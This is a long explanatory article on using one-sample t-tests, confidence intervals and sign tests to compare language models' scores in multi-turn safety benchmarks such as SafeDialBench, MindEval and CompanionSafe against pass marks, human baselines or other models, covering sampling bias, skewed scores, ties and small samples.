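# One-sample t-tests and sign tests for comparing language models with a reference in safety benchmarks

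## What is compared when a model's dialogue scores are set against a reference?

A safety benchmark for language models is a set of test situations and a rule for scoring what a model writes in them. Many benchmarks now use whole conversations, because people talk with chatbots over many turns and some failures only appear late. Each dialogue gets a score, and the evaluator wants to know whether the model does better or worse than a reference, such as a pass mark, a group of therapists or an older model.

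Two sets of dialogues rarely have exactly the same average score, so statistical tests help to judge whether the difference is larger than chance alone would usually produce. A one-sample t-test checks whether the mean of the scores differs from a given value, and a sign test checks whether scores fall above that value as often as below it. Both tests are easy to run, but *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

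### From a scenario to a score

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 4,053 dialogues in Chinese and English. A human annotator starts with one of 22 scenarios (such as healthcare or employment), a safety dimension such as privacy, and one of seven jailbreak attacks, which are tactics for talking a model into unsafe output. The annotator writes the user's first message, a language model answers, and the annotator steers the conversation from there for 3 to 10 turns. After expert review, this conversation becomes a fixed history. The tested model writes its own replies, but the text before each reply always comes from the stored conversation.

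The judge is the person or language model that scores the replies. In the main results, GPT-3.5 Turbo rates every reply from 1 to 10 on three abilities: identifying the risk, handling it, and staying consistent under pressure. The lowest turn rating becomes the dialogue score, and the average over dialogues gives the model mean. Cao and colleagues argue for using the lowest rating because one compromised reply can undermine a whole conversation.

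Other teams average the ratings over the turns of a dialogue. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), on models that take images as well as text, does this and then applies pass thresholds of 2.8 for safety and 2.5 for helpfulness. If the five replies in a dialogue were rated 9, 9, 9, 9 and 3, the dialogue would score 3 under the lowest-turn rule and 7.8 under averaging. With a pass mark of 7, it would fail under the first rule and pass under the second, and no statistical test run afterwards could correct for the choice of rule.

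A dialogue score does not require ratings of individual turns. In *MindEval*, a mental-health benchmark (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays a patient from a detailed written profile, the tested model plays the clinician, and a judge reads the finished 20-turn session as a whole. The judge gives five marks from 1 to 6 on criteria such as clinical accuracy and professional conduct. Their average is the dialogue score, and the average over 50 sessions, each with a different patient, is the model mean. Because the marks are averaged, a strong one can make up for a weak one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest mean of the twelve models at 3.83, got 4.58 for ethical and professional conduct but 3.11 for the quality of communication specific to AI systems. A test on this mean concerns general competence over a session rather than the worst moment in it.

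The third design records only a label for each dialogue. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,300 settings in which a simulated user talks with an AI companion, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner. The judge marks each dialogue safe or unsafe, and the model's score is the unsafe share. This share is also a mean, with unsafe dialogues coded as 1 and safe ones as 0, but it doesn't measure how bad the unsafe replies were. It also depends heavily on dialogue length. Averaged over ten models, the unsafe share rose from 9.80 percent in one-turn dialogues to 28.14 percent in seven-turn dialogues. Of the seven-turn dialogues that became unsafe, 83.58 percent were still safe after the first reply. A reference figure from short dialogues is therefore not a fair comparison for a model tested on long ones.

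SafeDialBench shows how much the choice of summary matters. Besides mean scores, Cao and colleagues report an attack success rate, which counts any score below 7 as a successful attack. Baichuan2-7B-Chat has the highest rate, 69.60 percent, and ChatGPT-4o has the lowest. Yet a plain average of each model's 18 published scores (three abilities in six safety dimensions) is slightly higher for Baichuan2-7B-Chat, at 7.44, than for ChatGPT-4o, at 7.33. This may be partly because of how the attack success rate combines the three abilities, and the plain average ignores how many dialogues each dimension has. Still, an evaluator who tests means could reach the opposite conclusion from one who counts failures.

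A more basic objection is that harm may not appear in any single reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article on chatbots and mental health, argues that risk often builds up over days or weeks of conversation, through compulsive use or withdrawal from other people, without any overtly unsafe text. If so, all three scoring designs miss this risk, and no test on their scores can detect it.

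### Kinds of reference

The simplest reference is a pass mark, such as 7 out of 10 in SafeDialBench. Whoever chooses the mark should give a reason for it, because changing it changes the result. *SaFeR-Steer* reports that looser thresholds raised every model's pass rate, though the order of the models stayed the same.

A scale midpoint looks less arbitrary. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated answers on a five-step scale from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree", with "Neutral" in the middle. If the steps count as 1 to 5, a mean above 3 is on the approving side of the scale. MindEval's scale has six steps and no middle one. Its arithmetic midpoint is 3.5, and four of the twelve models have a mean above that. An evaluator who mistakenly used half of 6 as the midpoint would find eight models above it. For the same data, Pombal and colleagues stress that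 every model stayed below 4.

A human baseline uses what people did as the reference. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots' responses to mental-health scenarios with those of licensed therapists. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with humans in only 32.4 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed.

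The remaining references are other models. An evaluator can use another model's published score or run that model on the same scenarios, as Liao and colleagues did with their ten. Using a published score avoids running the other model again, but the score comes from somebody else's run, perhaps with different dialogues. Running both models on the same scenarios gives a paired difference for each scenario, the evaluated model's score minus the other model's, which is compared with zero. Unlike a pass mark, a baseline or another model's score contains measurement error, and this changes which calculation is right.

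### A test on twenty dialogues

Suppose an older model is known to pass half of a large collection of hard dialogues, and a new model passes 15 of 20 dialogues from the same collection. Does the new model's pass rate on the whole collection differ from the older model's, or is the gap due to chance?

The null hypothesis is the statement that the evaluator tries to reject, here that the new model's true pass rate is also 50 percent. If it is, each dialogue is like a fair coin toss, and 20 tosses split 15 to 5 or more unevenly, in either direction, 4.1 percent of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.041. It is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions hold. It is not the probability that the two models are equally good, because the calculation assumes that they are. By a common convention, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when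 the p-value is below 0.05, so here the new model counts as different. With 14 passes instead of 15, the p-value would have been 0.115, and the evaluator would not have rejected the null hypothesis.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value. For 15 passes out of 20, the 95 percent interval for the true pass rate runs from about 51 to 91 percent. The method produces intervals that contain the true rate in at least 95 percent of repeated samples. This interval just excludes 50 percent, which agrees with the p-value, but it also shows that, with only 20 dialogues, the new model might be barely better than the old one or far better. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, puts intervals ahead of p-values for similar reasons, and his software for small evaluations gives no statistics below 15 items.

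A test's false-positive rate is how often, over many evaluations, it rejects a null hypothesis that is true. In the example, the evaluator rejects at 15 or more passes and at 5 or fewer, so if a new model is really no different, the evaluator would wrongly find a difference in 4.1 percent of evaluations. This calculation assumes that the judge's marks are correct. Arawjo found in simulations that tests on the raw scores of language-model judges reject true null hypotheses too often, and that close agreement between the judge and human raters does not prevent this.

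Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists. If the new model's true pass rate is 70 percent, a large improvement, a test on 20 dialogues will detect the improvement only about 42 percent of the time. A test on 100 dialogues will detect it about 98 percent of the time. So a nonsignificant result from a small evaluation is weak evidence that two models are alike.

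### The dialogues as a sample

In the example, the dialogues came from a larger collection, and the conclusion was about that collection. Most benchmarks have no such collection behind them. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the usual statistics then require us to assume that the questions in an evaluation were drawn at random from an imaginary, infinite "super-population" of questions. For dialogues, this would be all the conversations of the same kind that the evaluator might have used. The observed scores are the sample, and the test is about the model's mean score over the whole population.

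An evaluator may instead care only about the dialogues in the benchmark. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. In *New Report*, the summary of this work by NIST, the US standards institute, the confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also include the random variation in which questions ended up in the benchmark. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

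SafeDialBench is close to the extreme case. Its histories are fixed, and Cao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output, to zero, so a second run should give much the same replies. The remaining uncertainty is almost entirely about dialogues outside the set, and a test can address it only by assuming that the dialogues in the set were drawn at random.

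Benchmark dialogues often aren't a random sample from a population that anyone could describe. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1 percent of benchmarks used random sampling for at least part of their items, while 43.3 percent included items that their creators wrote by hand. SafeDialBench uses 22 scenarios chosen for variety, relevance and social sensitivity, and its annotators pushed each conversation towards a jailbreak. These are sensible ways to look for weaknesses, but the only population the dialogues might represent is the dialogues that these annotators would also have written, and a p-value about that population is hard to use.

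Random sampling by computer helps only in part. A script samples MindEval's patient attributes, so the possible profiles form a real population from which anyone can draw more. But about half of the 50 patients have severe symptoms, and Pombal and colleagues note that the mix of patients may not represent any population. They also left out conversations with imminent self-harm. CompanionSafe draws its personas at random from a filtered pool, but the simulated user has instructions to press for a particular failure, and Liao and colleagues chose the language model for that role partly because it provoked the most failures. The 28.14 percent therefore describes companions under deliberate pressure and doesn't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

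Collecting more dialogues does not correct a biased selection. Suppose 20 percent of all conversations are bad, and the people collecting them are twice as likely to pick a bad one. About 33 percent of the collection will then be bad, regardless of its size, and a larger collection will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested this on real conversations in which users had rated every response for satisfaction. They made responses that the user had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as others, then analysed the samples as though they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true value much less than 95 percent of the time.

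Kawano and colleagues add that researchers cannot detect such a skew, or confirm that a correction for it has worked, from the scored sample alone. Their remedy is to sample from a known pool in which every conversation has a known chance of selection. A company with logs of real traffic can do this. A researcher with 200 hand-written scenarios and no pool can still report which model did better on those 200, but would need to argue that the scenarios resemble real use before extending the result to conversations in general. The p-value is not evidence of that resemblance.

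## How does a one-sample t-test work, and when can its p-value be trusted?

Even if the dialogues are a fair sample of the conversations that matter, the mean score of a dozen of them will differ somewhat from the mean over the whole population. A one-sample t-test compares the gap between the observed mean and the reference with the error that chance usually introduces into a mean of that many scores:

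t = (mean − reference) / (SD / √n)

Here n is the number of dialogues and SD is the standard deviation of their scores, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from the mean.

### Twelve dialogues and a pass mark

Suppose a model's mean score on 12 dialogues is 7.6 on a scale from 1 to 10, with an SD of 0.8, and the pass mark is 7.0. The t statistic is the gap between the mean and the pass mark, 0.6 points, divided by the standard error. The standard error is the typical distance between the mean of 12 such scores and the population mean, which here is 0.8 / √12, or 0.23 points. This gives t = 2.60, so the mean is 2.6 standard errors above the pass mark. An evaluator needs four times as many dialogues to halve the standard error, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of dialogues.

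To find the SD, the evaluator squares each score's difference from the mean, adds the squares, divides by n − 1 and takes the square root. The divisor is 11 rather than 12 because the 12 differences always sum to zero, so any 11 of them determine the last. This divisor is called the degrees of freedom.

The t-distribution describes how t would vary from sample to sample if the true mean equalled the reference, and its shape depends on the degrees of freedom. With 11 degrees of freedom, t would be at least 2.60 from zero in either direction about 2.5 percent of the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.025, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis that the model's true mean is 7.0.

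The same mean and standard error also give a 95 percent confidence interval. With 11 degrees of freedom, 95 percent of t values lie between −2.20 and 2.20, so the interval extends 2.20 standard errors on each side of the mean, from 7.09 to 8.11. The test rejects a reference at the 0.05 level exactly when the reference lies outside this interval. A pass mark of 7.1 lies inside it, so the test would not have rejected that mark. The formula treats the reference as exact, which is appropriate for a pass mark but not for a measured score.

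### Student's problem

Student introduced the t-test in 1908 in *The Probable Error of a Mean*. Student was the pen name of William Sealy Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery in Dublin (Zabell, 2008, *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"*). The statistical methods of the time suited large samples, but brewing experiments produced short series of observations.

The usual method was to divide the gap by the standard error, as above, and look up the result in a table of the normal curve. This treats the SD of the sample as if it were the SD of the population. With thousands of observations the two are nearly equal, but with a dozen the sample SD may be far from the population SD, and when it is too small, an ordinary gap looks unusually large. In the example, the normal curve would give a p-value of 0.009 instead of 0.025. It would also give a narrower 95 percent interval,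 7.15 to 8.05, but intervals made this way from 12 scores contain the true mean only about 92 percent of the time, even if the scores are exactly normally distributed.

Student worked out how the gap between the sample mean and the population mean varies when it is measured in SDs estimated from the same small sample. An experimenter can use his result without knowing the population's true SD. For samples of 10, he compared his curve with a normal curve of matching spread and found that the normal curve "gives a false feeling of security" for large gaps. It put the odds at about 7,000 to 1 that the population mean lay no more than 1.3 sample SDs above the sample mean, when the real odds were about 550 to 1.

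Student's derivation had gaps. He guessed one of the distributions he needed from its first four moments (summary measures of its shape), and he assumed that the sample mean and sample SD were independent after showing only that they were uncorrelated. R. A. Fisher, who later popularized the test, sent him a complete proof in 1912. Fisher also rescaled Student's original quantity, z, into the t that evaluators use today.

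### What the p-value assumes

Student's result is exact only under certain conditions, including that the scores are independent. Independence fails when, for example, many dialogues share a scenario. The mean must also be worth testing. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, so one dialogue that falls from 8 to 2 lowers the mean as much as six dialogues that each lose a point. If the single large drop is much worse in practice, a t-test on the mean can be statistically sound and still fail to measure what the evaluator cares about.

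The last condition concerns the shape of the distribution. If the scores are normally distributed, the p-value is exact with two or more dialogues. If they aren't, the evaluator can rely on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent scores with finite variance is nearly normal.

Even when the sample mean is nearly normal, the t-distribution requires the sample variance to follow a particular distribution and to be independent of the mean, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Zabell notes that this independence holds only for normal distributions. The p-value is therefore an approximation for any other kind of score.

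The t-test's p-value is often a good approximation. Zabell recounts how Fisher analysed Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. A t-test on the 15 height differences gave a p-value of 0.0497. Fisher then went through all 32,768 ways of assigning plus or minus signs to the differences, a method that doesn't assume a normal distribution, and got 0.0527. The two values are very close, although only the first is below the 0.05 threshold.

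Student tested his curve by writing the heights of 3,000 criminals on pieces of cardboard, shuffling them and dealing out 750 samples of four. The curve fitted the results well. He concluded that his tables would serve for most laboratory and biological work, where distributions tend to have a "cocked hat" shape, with a hump in the middle and a tail on each side. Safety scores often don't have this shape. A model that behaves well in most dialogues and badly in a few will have most of its scores near the top of the scale and a tail of lower ones.

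### A tail of bad dialogues

Statisticians call such a lopsided distribution skewed. A single score in the tail can greatly change the test's result. If the model in the earlier example scores 1 in a thirteenth dialogue, its mean drops from 7.6 to 7.09 and its SD rises from 0.8 to 1.98. As a result, t falls from 2.60 to 0.17, and no evidence remains that the model beats the pass mark.

The more serious problem arises when the sample misses the tail. Suppose one in ten of a model's dialogues goes badly wrong and scores 2, while the rest score 8 or 9 with equal chance. The true mean is then 7.85. If the reference is also 7.85, the null hypothesis is true. About 28 percent of samples of 12 dialogues will contain no bad dialogue. In those samples the mean is around 8.5, the SD is only around 0.5, and t is usually about 4.

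An evaluator who wants to show that a model is above a pass mark may use a one-sided test, which counts only high values of t as evidence. At the 5 percent level, this test rejects the true null hypothesis in every sample without a bad dialogue, so its false-positive rate is 28 percent instead of 5. The opposite one-sided test, for a mean below the pass mark, rejects the true null in only 0.7 percent of samples, but it is also more likely to miss a model that is below the mark.

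These errors occur because the sample mean and sample variance are correlated when the distribution is lopsided. Zabell gives their covariance as the distribution's third central moment, a measure of lopsidedness, divided by n. With a tail of low scores, the covariance is negative, so a sample whose mean is too high tends to have an SD that is too small, and both push t upwards. When the mean is too low, the SD tends to be too large, which keeps t closer to zero than it should be.

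Student argued that errors in the mean and the SD would offset each other, because a sample mean far from the true mean would tend to come with a larger SD. This is right when the sample mean is off in the direction of the long tail, but in the other direction the errors compound. A two-sided test therefore rejects too often on one side and too rarely on the other. With mild skewness these partly cancel, so two-sided tests are more reliable than one-sided ones. In the example the skewness is too strong for that, and a two-sided test also has a false-positive rate of about 28 percent.

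Using more dialogues helps because a larger sample rarely misses the tail of low scores. With 100 dialogues from the same model, the false-positive rate of the one-sided test for a mean above the reference falls to about 8 percent. Checking a small sample for skewness helps less, because the misleading samples are the ones with no low scores.

### When every dialogue passes

This problem becomes extreme for pass/fail scores when the pass rate is near 100 percent. If a model's true pass rate is 95 percent, it has a 36 percent chance of passing all 20 dialogues in a test. Every score is then 1, the SD is zero, and the formula divides by zero. The confidence interval runs from 100 percent to 100 percent, which wrongly implies that the model never fails.

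An evaluator who ignored the warning would reject any reference below 100 percent, even though a model with a true pass rate of 90 percent passes all 20 dialogues 12 percent of the time. Over repeated evaluations of the 95 percent model, a nominal 95 percent t interval contains the true rate only about 64 percent of the time, and almost all of the misses come from perfect scores.

Student also got SDs of zero. His source had grouped heights by the inch, so occasionally all four men in a sample had the same recorded height, and the test value was infinite. This happened in three of his 750 samples, and he replaced the infinite values with the next largest ones. He attributed the problem to coarse measurement, since four men measured finely enough would almost never have exactly the same height. An evaluator can sometimes measure more finely by replacing a pass/fail mark with a detailed rating,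 but not if the question is whether the model passed.

Bowyer and colleagues show that this happens in real evaluations. They calculated normal-curve intervals for models on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15. Some intervals had no width, and others ran past the end of the scale. The t-test's interval can also run past the end of the scale. For 19 passes out of 20, it runs from 85 to 105 percent.

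For a single model's pass rate, they recommend two other intervals. The Wilson score interval uses the fact that the true pass rate determines the variance of the scores. If the true rate is 90 percent, the SD of the scores must be 0.3, regardless of the sample. The method goes through the possible true rates, calculates the standard error each would imply, and keeps those compatible with the observed share of passes. For 20 passes out of 20, it gives an interval from 84 to 100 percent.

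The Bayesian alternative treats every pass rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible before updating on the data. For 20 passes out of 20, it gives an interval of 84 to 99.9 percent. A third option, the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses exact binomial probabilities and gives 83 to 100 percent. It guarantees at least 95 percent coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues rank it lower because it is usually wider than necessary. For a safety claim, an evaluator might reasonably prefer the guarantee.

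### How many dialogues are enough

Intervals can also fail, less visibly, when scores are not perfect. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by simulating evaluations with known pass rates. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100 percent, generated 200 data sets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and repeated the experiment five times. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, nominal 95 percent intervals based on the normal curve contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores many times, also fell short in small samples, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal rates.

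The Bayesian method had an advantage in this comparison because the simulation drew the true rates from the same flat distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, including one for models expected to perform well and one for models expected to perform badly. The Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones, especially in small samples. The Wilson interval doesn't assume any distribution of true rates, so it is easier to defend than the Bayesian one.

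These intervals use the normal multiplier of 1.96 instead of the larger one from the t-distribution, so the 92.5 percent is not strictly a result about t-tests. The difference hardly matters with 100 items, where the t multiplier is 1.98, but with three items the t multiplier is 4.30, more than twice the normal one. In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues tried t intervals for the difference between two models' pass rates. Coverage improved, but in the smallest samples the intervals were more than 1 wide. Bowyer and colleagues dismiss these as useless because an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the truth. This is a little too harsh, since a difference between two pass rates can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, but an interval that covers half of that range is still not much help.

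Miller accepts the normal approximation more readily. He recommends an interval of the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors for any evaluation with many questions and scores with finite variance, and he considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary means. His standard error is SD / √n, as in the t-test. The benchmarks in his examples have between 164 and several thousand questions, and at those sizes the normal and t multipliers differ by less than 1 percent.

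The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of items. They deliberately don't name a sample size at which it becomes safe, and no single size would work, because the size needed depends on the pass rate. With 100 dialogues and a true pass rate of 50 percent, the normal interval contains the true rate about 94 percent of the time. If the true rate is 99 percent, coverage drops to about 63 percent, because more than a third of samples contain no failures. With 1,000 dialogues at that rate, the evaluator can expect about ten failures, and coverage recovers to about 93 percent.

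For pass/fail scores, the number of failures is a better guide to whether the p-value can be trusted than the number of dialogues. This is a problem for safety work, because good models rarely fail. Miller's advice suits a companion chatbot that fails in a quarter of 1,300 dialogues, but not a model that fails in two of 200.

### Six safety items

The t-test formula can also be applied to numbers that are not a sample of anything. In *Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care* (Sblendorio, Dentamaro and colleagues, 2026), five experts rated 17 language models on a scale from 1 to 7. The first part of the rating covers safety in six items, including patient safety, bias, calculation and the refusal of unsafe requests. Each model has one agreed score per item. The study calculates a mean, an SD and a 95 percent t interval with 5 degrees of freedom from each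 model's six scores.

For OpenAI's o1-preview, the mean is 6.36 and the interval runs from 5.71 to 7.02, slightly above the scale's maximum of 7. This can happen when there are only a few scores and they are high, because the t formula does not account for the scale's limits. Sblendorio and colleagues state that they did not cut the intervals off at 7 and describe them as descriptive measures of variation between items.

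That description is important because the intervals would be hard to defend as statements about a true mean. Reading them that way would require the six items to be random draws from a large population of safety items, but the framework's designers chose them to cover different things. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small medical model, scored 6.00 for refusing unsafe requests and 1.00 for calculation. Its interval, from 2.35 to 5.82, is wide because refusing and calculating are different skills. The interval doesn't show how much the score would change if the experts tested the model again with new prompts on the same six items.

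Readers could easily mistake these descriptive intervals for tests. The study requires a safety mean of at least 6.0. Of the six models that met its safety criteria, three (o1-preview, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental) have intervals that include 6.0, so a t-test would not find them significantly above the threshold. The study also rejects any model with a single item below 5, because strength elsewhere cannot make up for a critical safety failure. DeepSeek-R1 fails this rule because it scored 3.38 for refusing unsafe requests, despite scoring 7.00 for calculation, and a t-test on its mean of 5.11 would not check for such a failure.

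### Guarantees without normality

Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that no useful test of the mean can keep its false-positive rate at or below 5 percent for scores of every shape. If a test does this for every distribution with a finite mean, it also rejects at most 5 percent of the time when the null hypothesis is false. It therefore detects a real difference no more often than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5 percent of the time.

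The argument relies on rare, extreme values. Suppose one model has a true mean of 7.6, and a second model behaves identically except that one dialogue in 10,000 scores about −6,000. The second model's true mean is then 7.0. A sample of 12 dialogues contains no such score 99.9 percent of the time, so the two models produce practically the same data. A test that rarely rejects 7.0 for the second model must therefore rarely reject it for the first. The same argument works for any sample size and any gap between the means, because the extreme score can always be made rarer and more extreme.

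A score on a scale from 1 to 10 can't be as extreme as −6,000, so one dialogue in 10,000 can lower a mean of 7.6 by less than 0.001 points. Because the scale limits how much unseen scores can affect the mean, a test can be both valid and useful. Pass/fail scores are the easiest case because the pass rate determines their whole distribution, so exact binomial probabilities are valid for any number of dialogues.

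For ratings, Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, proved a bound that holds for independent scores of any shape between two limits. It gives a 95 percent interval that extends on each side of the mean by

(highest possible score − lowest possible score) × √(ln 40 / 2n)

where ln is the natural logarithm and 40 is 2 divided by 0.05. For 12 dialogues on a scale from 1 to 10, this is about 3.5 points, seven times the half-width of the t interval. A mean of 7.6 would be compatible with any true mean from 4.1 to the top of the scale. An evaluator would need about 415 dialogues before a gap of 0.6 points reached significance.

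The bound is so wide because it doesn't use the observed SD and has to hold even in the worst case, where half the scores are 1 and half are 10. Other valid methods can be tighter, but a version of Bahadur and Savage's argument limits them too. Suppose each score from the model with a true mean of 7.6 had a one in eleven chance of being replaced with a 1. The mean would fall to 7.0, but 32 percent of samples of 12 would contain no replaced scores and look exactly like samples from the original model. A valid test can reject 7.0 for the altered model at most 5 percent of the time, so it can reject 7.0 for the original model at most 0.05 / 0.32 of the time, or about 16 percent.

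A t-test on 12 dialogues would detect the same difference about 66 percent of the time if the scores were normal with an SD of 0.8. It gains this power by assuming there is no hidden group of very bad dialogues, which 12 dialogues are too few to check.

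## How does a sign test work, and what does it leave out?

A sign test uses only whether each dialogue falls above or below the reference. Because it doesn't test the mean, it doesn't need the t-test's assumption about unseen bad dialogues. Its probabilities are exact for any number of dialogues.

### Ten dialogues out of twelve

The evaluator marks a dialogue with a plus if its score is above the reference and with a minus if it is below, and sets aside any dialogue that equals the reference. Under the null hypothesis a plus is as likely as a minus, so each sign is like the toss of a fair coin. With n signs, the probability of exactly k pluses is

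C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k dialogues out of n.

Suppose 10 of 12 dialogues score above a pass mark of 7 (a plus) and two score below it (a minus). If pluses and minuses are equally likely, each of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 signs is equally likely too. Ten pluses occur in 66 of them, eleven in 12 and twelve in one, which makes 79. A two-sided test also counts the 79 sequences with two or fewer pluses, so the p-value is 158/4,096, or 0.039. With nine pluses, it would be 0.146.

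Because the p-value jumps like this, the false-positive rate is usually well below 5 percent. With eight signs, a 7-to-1 split gives a p-value of 0.070, so the result is significant only if all eight signs agree, which happens by chance 0.8 percent of the time. A two-sided test needs at least six signs to reach significance, because five pluses out of five give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, while six out of six give 2/64, or 0.031. Dialogues that equal the reference don't count toward this minimum, so if 195 of 200 do, only five signs remain and the test cannot give a significant result.

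McGill University's *The sign test*, a teaching note, tabulates the probabilities for up to 50 signs and gives a normal approximation for larger samples. The approximation is close even with ten signs. For 8 pluses and 2 minuses, it gives a one-sided p-value of 0.057, and the exact value is 0.055.

### Eighty-two years of christenings

The sign test is much older than the t-test. In 1710 the physician John Arbuthnot, in *An Argument for Divine Providence*, listed the numbers of boys and girls christened in London in each of 82 years. Boys outnumbered girls every year. If boys and girls had been equally likely to outnumber each other in any year, the probability of boys doing so in all 82 would be (1/2)^82, or about 1 in 4.8 × 10^24. Arbuthnot concluded that the pattern was due to divine providence rather than chance.

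The calculation rules out an even chance of a boy or a girl, but it doesn't support the rest of his conclusion. If each birth were slightly more likely to be a boy, the same run of years with more boys than girls would occur without any design. Similarly, a tiny p-value in an evaluation shows that the scores tend to fall on one side of the reference, but it doesn't identify the cause.

The sign test ignores the size of each difference. In Arbuthnot's data, boys outnumbered girls by 82 in 1703 and by 800 in 1698, but each year counts as one plus. *The Statistical Sign Test* (Dixon and Mood, 1946) provides tables for up to 100 pairs of observations and compares the test's efficiency with that of the t-test, which needs fewer observations when the scores are normally distributed.

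### What the signs must satisfy

The sign test assumes that the signs are independent, as a t-test assumes the scores are, and that each sign has an even chance of being a plus under the null hypothesis. The scores don't have to be normally distributed or symmetric. MathWorld's *Sign Test* contrasts this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the ranked sizes of the differences and requires symmetry.

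The sign test is a test of the median, as textbooks often describe it, if no score can equal the reference exactly. An even chance of a plus then means that the reference is the median, the value with half of the population below it and half above. With ties, the test can reject the null hypothesis even when the median equals the reference. Suppose 60 percent of a model's dialogues score 4, 30 percent score 5 and 10 percent score 3. The median is 4, but against a reference of 4 there are three pluses for every minus, so the test will reject the null hypothesis if the sample is large enough.

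When a sign test is applied to paired scores, it concerns the differences within pairs, so a significant result does not show that the model ahead on most scenarios has the higher median score. Suppose one model scores 9, 3 and 4 on three scenarios and another scores 8, 2 and 7. The first model is ahead on two of the three, and the median of the paired differences is +1, but its median score is 4 and the other model's is 7.

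When scores rarely tie, the same coin-toss probabilities give a confidence interval for the median. *The Sign Test*, a set of University of Minnesota course notes, explains how to find the interval by sorting the scores and counting in equally far from both ends. With 12 dialogues, the range from the third-lowest score to the third-highest contains the population median at least 96.1 percent of the time. Using the fourth-lowest and fourth-highest scores instead reduces this to 85.4 percent, so this method can't give an interval of exactly 95 percent.

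The sign test needs only these weak assumptions because it ignores how far each score is from the pass mark. In the example with 10 pluses and 2 minuses, a thirteenth dialogue below the pass mark would raise the p-value from 0.039 to 0.092, whether it scored 6.9, a near miss, or 1, which might mean that the model encouraged someone to harm themselves. In the earlier example, a score of 1 reduced the t statistic almost to zero, which was a crude response to one terrible dialogue, but the sign test can't respond to severity at all.

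### Four ways to treat a tie

Suppose that 7 of 12 dialogues score above the reference (pluses), 1 scores below it and 4 equal it. Evaluators usually drop the ties. Bian, McAleer and Wong (2010) report in *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties* that Dixon and Mood first recommended counting half of the ties as pluses. Bian and colleagues keep ties as a third possible outcome. They estimate its probability from the sample, here one third, and calculate how often the pluses would lead by at least as much as they do. A stricter evaluator can count the ties against the claim that the model is above the reference, which gives 7 dialogues for the claim and 5 against it.

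| Treatment of the 4 ties | What the evaluator compares with chance | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 7 pluses out of 8 | 0.070 |
| Split them evenly | 9 pluses out of 12 | 0.146 |
| Keep them as a third outcome | A lead of 6 among 12, with a third of dialogues tied | 0.0496 |
| Count them against the claim | 7 pluses out of 12 | 0.774 |

One of the four results is significant, so an evaluator who decided how to treat ties after seeing the scores could also choose the conclusion. Tossing a coin for each tie doesn't solve this problem. Bian and colleagues cite proofs by Putter and Hemelrijk that it is always worse than a fixed rule.

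Dropping ties has critics on both sides. The University of Minnesota instructor calls it "honest cheating" because it makes it too easy to get a significant result. In his example, 21 of 25 differences are positive, and the one-sided p-value is 0.00046. Adding a million zero differences doesn't change the p-value, even though the two treatments then give the same result in almost every case. He argues that researchers want to know whether the median differs from the reference, and that a million zeros are overwhelming evidence that it doesn't. He prefers the strict count in the last row of the table.

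Bian and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that dropping ties wastes information and makes real differences too hard to detect. They simulated 100,000 samples of ten observations each. When 50 percent of observations were ties, 40 percent were pluses and 10 percent were minuses, a one-sided sign test detected the difference 18.5 percent of the time and their trinomial test detected it 31.2 percent of the time. When pluses and minuses were equally common, the sign test wrongly found a difference 1.3 percent of the time and the trinomial test 3.3 percent. The trinomial test therefore gains power largely because its false positive rate is closer to the 5 percent that the evaluator allows.

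They also claim an advantage in large samples, but this is doubtful because, when the tie rate is estimated from the data, both tests compare the same lead with the same standard error, the square root of the number of non-tied observations. Estimating the tie rate is also a weakness in small samples. The p-value of 0.0496 in the table would exceed 0.05 if the true tie rate were slightly below one third.

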